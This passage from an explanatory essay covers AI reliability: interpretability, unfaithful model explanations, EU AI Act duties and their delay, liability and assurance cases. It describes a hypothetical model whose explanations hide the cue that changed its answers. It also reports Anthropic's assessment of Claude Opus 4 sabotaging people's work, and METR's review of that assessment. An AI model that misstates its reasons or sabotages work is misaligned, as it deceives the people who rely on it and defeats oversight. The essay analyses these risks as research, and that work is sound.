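Changing a component gives better evidence than a heat map, because it tests a cause. If engineers switch off one attention head and adding the hospital code no longer changes the diagnosis, that head was probably carrying the shortcut. They would still need images from other hospitals to show the repaired model works. They also couldn't assume they had found every route the shortcut takes, since clues to the hospital may be spread across most of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use signs of a patient's age, sex or race that people can't see in a scan.

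Measuring a model's internal activity can improve reliability without explaining much about how the model works. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal activity, and the classifiers' verdicts were more accurate than those the models gave in words. An airline could use such a classifier as an extra check after measuring its error rate, as it would for any other component. For now, interpretability is better at revealing particular faults than at showing that a large model has none.

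### Whether models give their real reasons

Language models can also describe their own reasoning, which is much easier to read than internal activity. But the description is another output, and it may leave out what determined the answer. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* says that on some hard problems, a model can't reach the answer without writing out its steps, so the text is part of the process. On a simpler task, such as recognising an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, the model may explain itself only because it learned to do so in training. That kind of transparency is less stable, and the paper warns that it could disappear. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in an internal form that people can't read.

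Engineers can test a model's explanations by changing something that might influence its answers. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays, then reads them again with a note saying that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia. It changes 40 answers, but its explanations mention the note in only 10 of those cases and describe shadows on the lungs in the other 30. If a second reading without the note changes only five answers, the note probably caused most of the 40 changes, and most of the explanations omitted its influence, even though each might have looked convincing on its own.

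Fluent writing is a poor guide to whether advice is sound. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes a test in which a third of a chatbot's cancer treatment recommendations departed at least partly from clinical guidelines. The errors were hard for non-experts to spot because the chatbot mixed them with accurate text.

A model's stated reasons are still worth monitoring. If a model writes that it will base its diagnosis on an X-ray's hospital code, engineers have a good reason to investigate. Even if it never mentions the code, they need to test whether adding or removing the code changes the diagnosis.

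### Which safety task needs which understanding

"Explainable" can refer to four kinds of understanding, and a system may offer some without the others.

| Understanding of | In the X-ray example | Safety tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The classifier ranks images for a doctor and does not choose treatments | Setting error limits and ruling out unsuitable uses |
| Behaviour | It does worse on images from new hospitals | Approving release, planning fallbacks and deciding when to rely on it |
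| Single decisions | It flagged this patient because of a shadow on the left lung | Correcting individual errors, answering patients and investigating accidents |
| Internal mechanism | Certain components respond to the hospital code | Finding unsuspected shortcuts and repairing them precisely |

A system's purpose includes the values built into it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, describes a hypothetical algorithm that recommends chemotherapy to a patient who can't tell whether it favours a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a system show several treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This solves much of the problem without revealing how the algorithm works, provided the list includes the option the patient would have wanted.

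Knowledge of how a system behaves can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that correctly gives more serious cancer diagnoses to people living near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep giving those diagnoses and send patients for unnecessary surgery. Doctors might not notice, because they can't see that a tumour they removed would have remained harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. But if staff could see that the model used postcodes, they might think to review it when the factory closed. Interpretable models therefore help people foresee failures that earlier tests could not cover.

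How much explanation people need for a single decision depends partly on whether they can check the answer another way. If a network reads a date from a death certificate, a clerk can compare the two and the customer can correct the date, without either knowing how the network recognised the numbers. A judge can't yet check a prediction that someone will be arrested within two years. The defendant needs at least to know which facts the system used and how they affected the score, which an interpretable model can show directly.

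The need for explanations also depends on how autonomous a system is. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction depends on whether the person in charge really checks the output, and Véliz and colleagues warn that people tend to trust algorithms too much. A hospital that justified using a black box because a doctor reviews its output would therefore need to measure how many of its errors doctors catch.

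## Legal duties and independent proof

The EU's AI Act will require the maker of an X-ray classifier to design it so that doctors can oversee it effectively. A maker could do this well but lack the records to prove it, or have excellent records for a classifier that misses a third of pneumonia cases. Laws on AI therefore have to cover evidence as well as duties, and they differ in who checks the evidence and when.

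### What the AI Act requires

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The X-ray classifier would normally be high-risk as a medical device. The airline's certificate reader probably would not be, because refund claims are not among the listed uses.

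In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the wording of the four articles that matter most for reliability and safety.

| Article | Main duty | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support AI literacy among staff | Weaker duty, already in force |
| 9 | Manage risks and test before sale | Same wording, later start |
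| 13 | Supply instructions for use | Same wording, later start |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Same wording, later start |
| 15 | Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same wording, later start |

Under *Article 9*, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, a company that sells CV-sorting software to employers must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns after release. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. This addresses part of Khlaaf's criticism of AI developers, because the process starts from possible harms rather than the developer's intentions.

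The company must also test the software before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, it might let the software rank at most 5% of qualified applicants too low to get an interview. Setting the limit before testing stops the company from choosing one to fit its results. But the Act doesn't set any numerical limits itself, and it requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable. In practice the company makes that judgment first, and an authority may disagree later.

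*Article 13* requires the instructions for deployers to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and the known circumstances that could lower it. When appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban black-box systems. The job applicants don't receive these instructions, although a separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

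*Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise placing this duty mainly on providers, since much of the bias depends on the setting in which people work. A provider can't, for example, give a hurried recruiter more time. Awareness is also a modest aim, because warnings often change people's opinions more than their decisions. The word "effectively" sets a more demanding standard, and an authority could rely on it to ask how many of the software's errors recruiters catch.

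*Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must also reduce the risk from feedback loops as far as possible. For example, CV-sorting software that learns from the careers of people it helped to select has no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done, so its early mistakes may become permanent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the article's legal terms to those of machine-learning research, because engineers can't test for "robustness" until they know which kind the law means. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

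Article 4 applies to all AI systems, so it covers the airline too. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must only "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level or show that staff learned anything. The Omnibus cites the burden on small companies as a reason for the change. The measures must still take account of people's experience and the setting in which they use the system, so a general video about chatbots might not be enough for claims staff who check death certificates.

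### The delay and its critics

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but they now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the Omnibus, the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that had to supervise companies were all late. Keeping the old dates would have made compliance much more expensive. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed tying the start to when this support was ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules may again be due before the standards are ready.

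For some products the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. If the CV-sorting software goes on sale in November 2027, the company can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that were lawful at launch, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements, since a significant change would bring in all the rules at once.

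The Omnibus treats machinery differently from other products by removing machines, and AI safety components in them, from the Act's direct duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The stated aim is to avoid overlap between the two laws.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani fear that the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones, and complain that machinery has no equivalent rules in the meantime.

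The second complaint is less serious than it sounds, because the Act's duties for other products don't start until 2 August 2028 either. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. The fear of weaker rules is harder to dismiss, because nobody can compare the two sets of requirements until the Commission has written the new ones. Other products could see similar changes, since the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because a product law gives equal or better protection.

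Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety. The forklift's brake would still count, because its failure would endanger people.

Others think the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The second criticism is largely true of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15, since companies will face the same text later. Whether that text is too demanding depends heavily on the standards, which will define words such as "appropriate" in terms a company can test.

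### What a harmonised standard proves

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge that assumption with evidence.

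The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC, which wrote it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) and described it as part of a broader set, with the rest still to come. The Commission listed it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

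EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, such as who approves a design and how staff record tests. Following it is evidence that the company is well organised, but doesn't show that the CV-sorting software ranks applicants correctly. Two companies could follow the same procedures, yet one's software could overlook 3% of qualified applicants and the other's 20%, if the second company had set itself a looser limit. Buyers would learn more from standards on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, particularly if those standards specified how to measure each.

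CEN and CENELEC have sped up their work on standards. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins approval in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, so the first may contain a flaw that someone has already pointed out. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Standards bodies are private organisations, and much of their expertise comes from the companies that will have to comply. Outsiders need to know who argued for a lenient limit to judge whether it is reasonable.

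For most uses in Annex III, no outsider checks the product before sale. The provider prepares technical documentation, assesses its own system and signs a declaration that the system complies. Within Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. An authority can inspect the CV-sorting software later and fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but by then the software may have ranked thousands of people. The X-ray classifier, by contrast, usually needs an independent assessment under medical-device law.

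### Who pays when a system causes harm

A fine goes to the state, so an injured person needs a separate claim for compensation. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

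A patient harmed by an X-ray classifier could rarely show how the classifier went wrong. The Directive therefore lets courts order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the maker refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker may rebut these presumptions. Records from Article 9 could help either side, depending on what they contain.

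The law also holds a maker liable for defects caused by updates it controls, so the maker can't blame a later version of the model. Its preamble states that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a long list of disclaimers gives a company only limited protection. If a doctor also missed the pneumonia, the maker still owes the patient the full amount, though it may seek a contribution from the doctor. By contrast, the jury in the Autopilot trial held Tesla responsible for only a third of the harm.

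The Directive would not have helped Jake Moffatt, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket. Moffatt won under the Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed a duty of care, carelessly made an untrue statement, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada produced no evidence of how it kept those answers accurate.

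A more careful airline might have defended itself by showing, for example, that it checked every reply against current policy. So under negligence law, a customer can lose money because of a wrong answer and recover nothing. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

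### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a framework for managing AI risks. It groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where and how the organisation will use a system), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for every other quality of trustworthy AI. But the framework sets no limits on risk, and organisations don't have to follow it.

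On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

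Officials later met the six companies and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and agree minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. So the companies will choose their auditors before agreeing the standards. The auditors could use the extra month to study the systems, but a company could also pick a firm whose methods suit it and then help write standards that match those methods.

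Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair. Financial auditors work to public accounting standards and can lose their licences, whereas AI model auditors may have neither a common method nor a regulator. An audit of internal controls also does not measure how often a model fails. It might establish that a company always holds a safety meeting before release without showing whether the people at the meeting had good evidence.

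### Building an assurance case

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made such cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain why their own platforms were safe, instead of only following general rules.

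The airline could write one for its certificate reader. It should start with a claim that evidence could refute: the software causes fewer than 10 customers a year to lose a bereavement fare they are entitled to. The airline receives 9,500 valid fare claims a year. A customer could lose the fare if the software rejected the claim by itself, if staff confirmed a wrong recommendation to reject it, or if the customer gave up before staff decided, so the argument has to address all three. It might look like this, with invented evidence.

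| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't reject a claim by itself | A mathematical proof that the program in front of the claims database records no rejection without staff approval | Staff might use an older way into the database | The airline has closed it and checks the logs weekly |
| The software recommends rejecting few valid claims | 38 wrong recommendations in a test of 2,000 valid certificates | A new route could bring more handwritten certificates | The airline counts them monthly and repeats the test if their share rises |
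| Staff catch nearly all wrong recommendations | Staff confirmed only 2 of 300 in a trial | Staff may take more care in a trial | Supervisors mix known errors into ordinary work |
| Customers don't give up before staff decide | None | A customer who has to send a new scan may never reply | None |

At the error rate found in the test, the software would wrongly recommend rejecting about 180 valid claims a year. The 95% upper bounds are 2.5% for the share of valid claims the software wrongly recommends rejecting and 2.1% for the share of those wrong recommendations that staff confirm. If neither true rate exceeds its bound, the software makes at most about 237 wrong recommendations a year and staff confirm about 5 of them, which is within the limit. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the airline can be at least 90% confident in this result.

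The last supporting claim has no evidence. If 4% of valid claims arrive as poor scans, the software will ask 380 customers for a new one. If one in 20 of them never replies, 19 people lose their fares, and the main claim is false. The airline could have staff phone these customers or read the poor scans themselves. It would then need to measure how many people still gave up.

A checklist audit would probably miss this problem. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no checks for the AI Act, including whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. The airline could truthfully answer yes to both while 19 customers a year lost their money, because nobody had recorded an unanswered email as an error.

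Checklists are cheap, they stop people from forgetting known problems, and two auditors will usually give the same answers. Reviewers of an assurance case need to know the subject well, and may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. A checklist works best when the safe way to do something is already well understood, such as keeping a backup separate from the main database. A new use of AI has fewer settled answers, so it is more important for reviewers to see the reasoning. The airline could use a checklist to establish that test reports exist and an assurance case to explain why the results are good enough.

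### Assurance cases for AI, and the risk of self-deception

Self-driving vehicle companies have used assurance cases more than most AI developers. Waymo published its approach in 2023. But an assurance case that satisfies the company that wrote it may not satisfy others who share the risk. In April 2025 the trucking company Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora said this wasn't necessary for safety.

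In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that a general-purpose model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would not try even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The airline's first supporting claim is an argument from control, since it is true whatever the model does. Arguments from inability become harder to make as models improve, and arguments about what a model would try to do require evidence about its behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

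In October 2025 Anthropic published a report of this kind on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The research organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but disagreed with some of the arguments and evidence. The review shows readers where the case is weak, which a simple pass certificate would not.

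The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish". They had left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the chance to deal with the one that probably destroyed the aircraft.

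In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson argued that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also noted that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than other methods. This lack of comparisons is a serious problem because industries that use safety cases also have inspectors, experienced engineers and strict operating rules, so a good accident record doesn't show how much the written argument contributed.

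Defenders reply that a better method can reduce the bias. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then answer them or accept the remaining doubt. The column of doubts in the airline's case serves the same purpose. Confirmation bias also affects other kinds of evidence, since a developer who expects a model to pass can choose easy tests or stop looking for shortcuts such as the hospital code.

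The reply shows how to write a better case, but not how to motivate people to write one. A claims manager with a bonus for launching on time has little reason to ask how many customers never sent a new scan. The airline could have a separate team ask such questions, and give it access to data and staff and the authority to delay the launch. It could also publish the team's objections beside its own answers, as happened with METR's review. A regulator or court would then see which doubts the airline knew about when it decided to go ahead.
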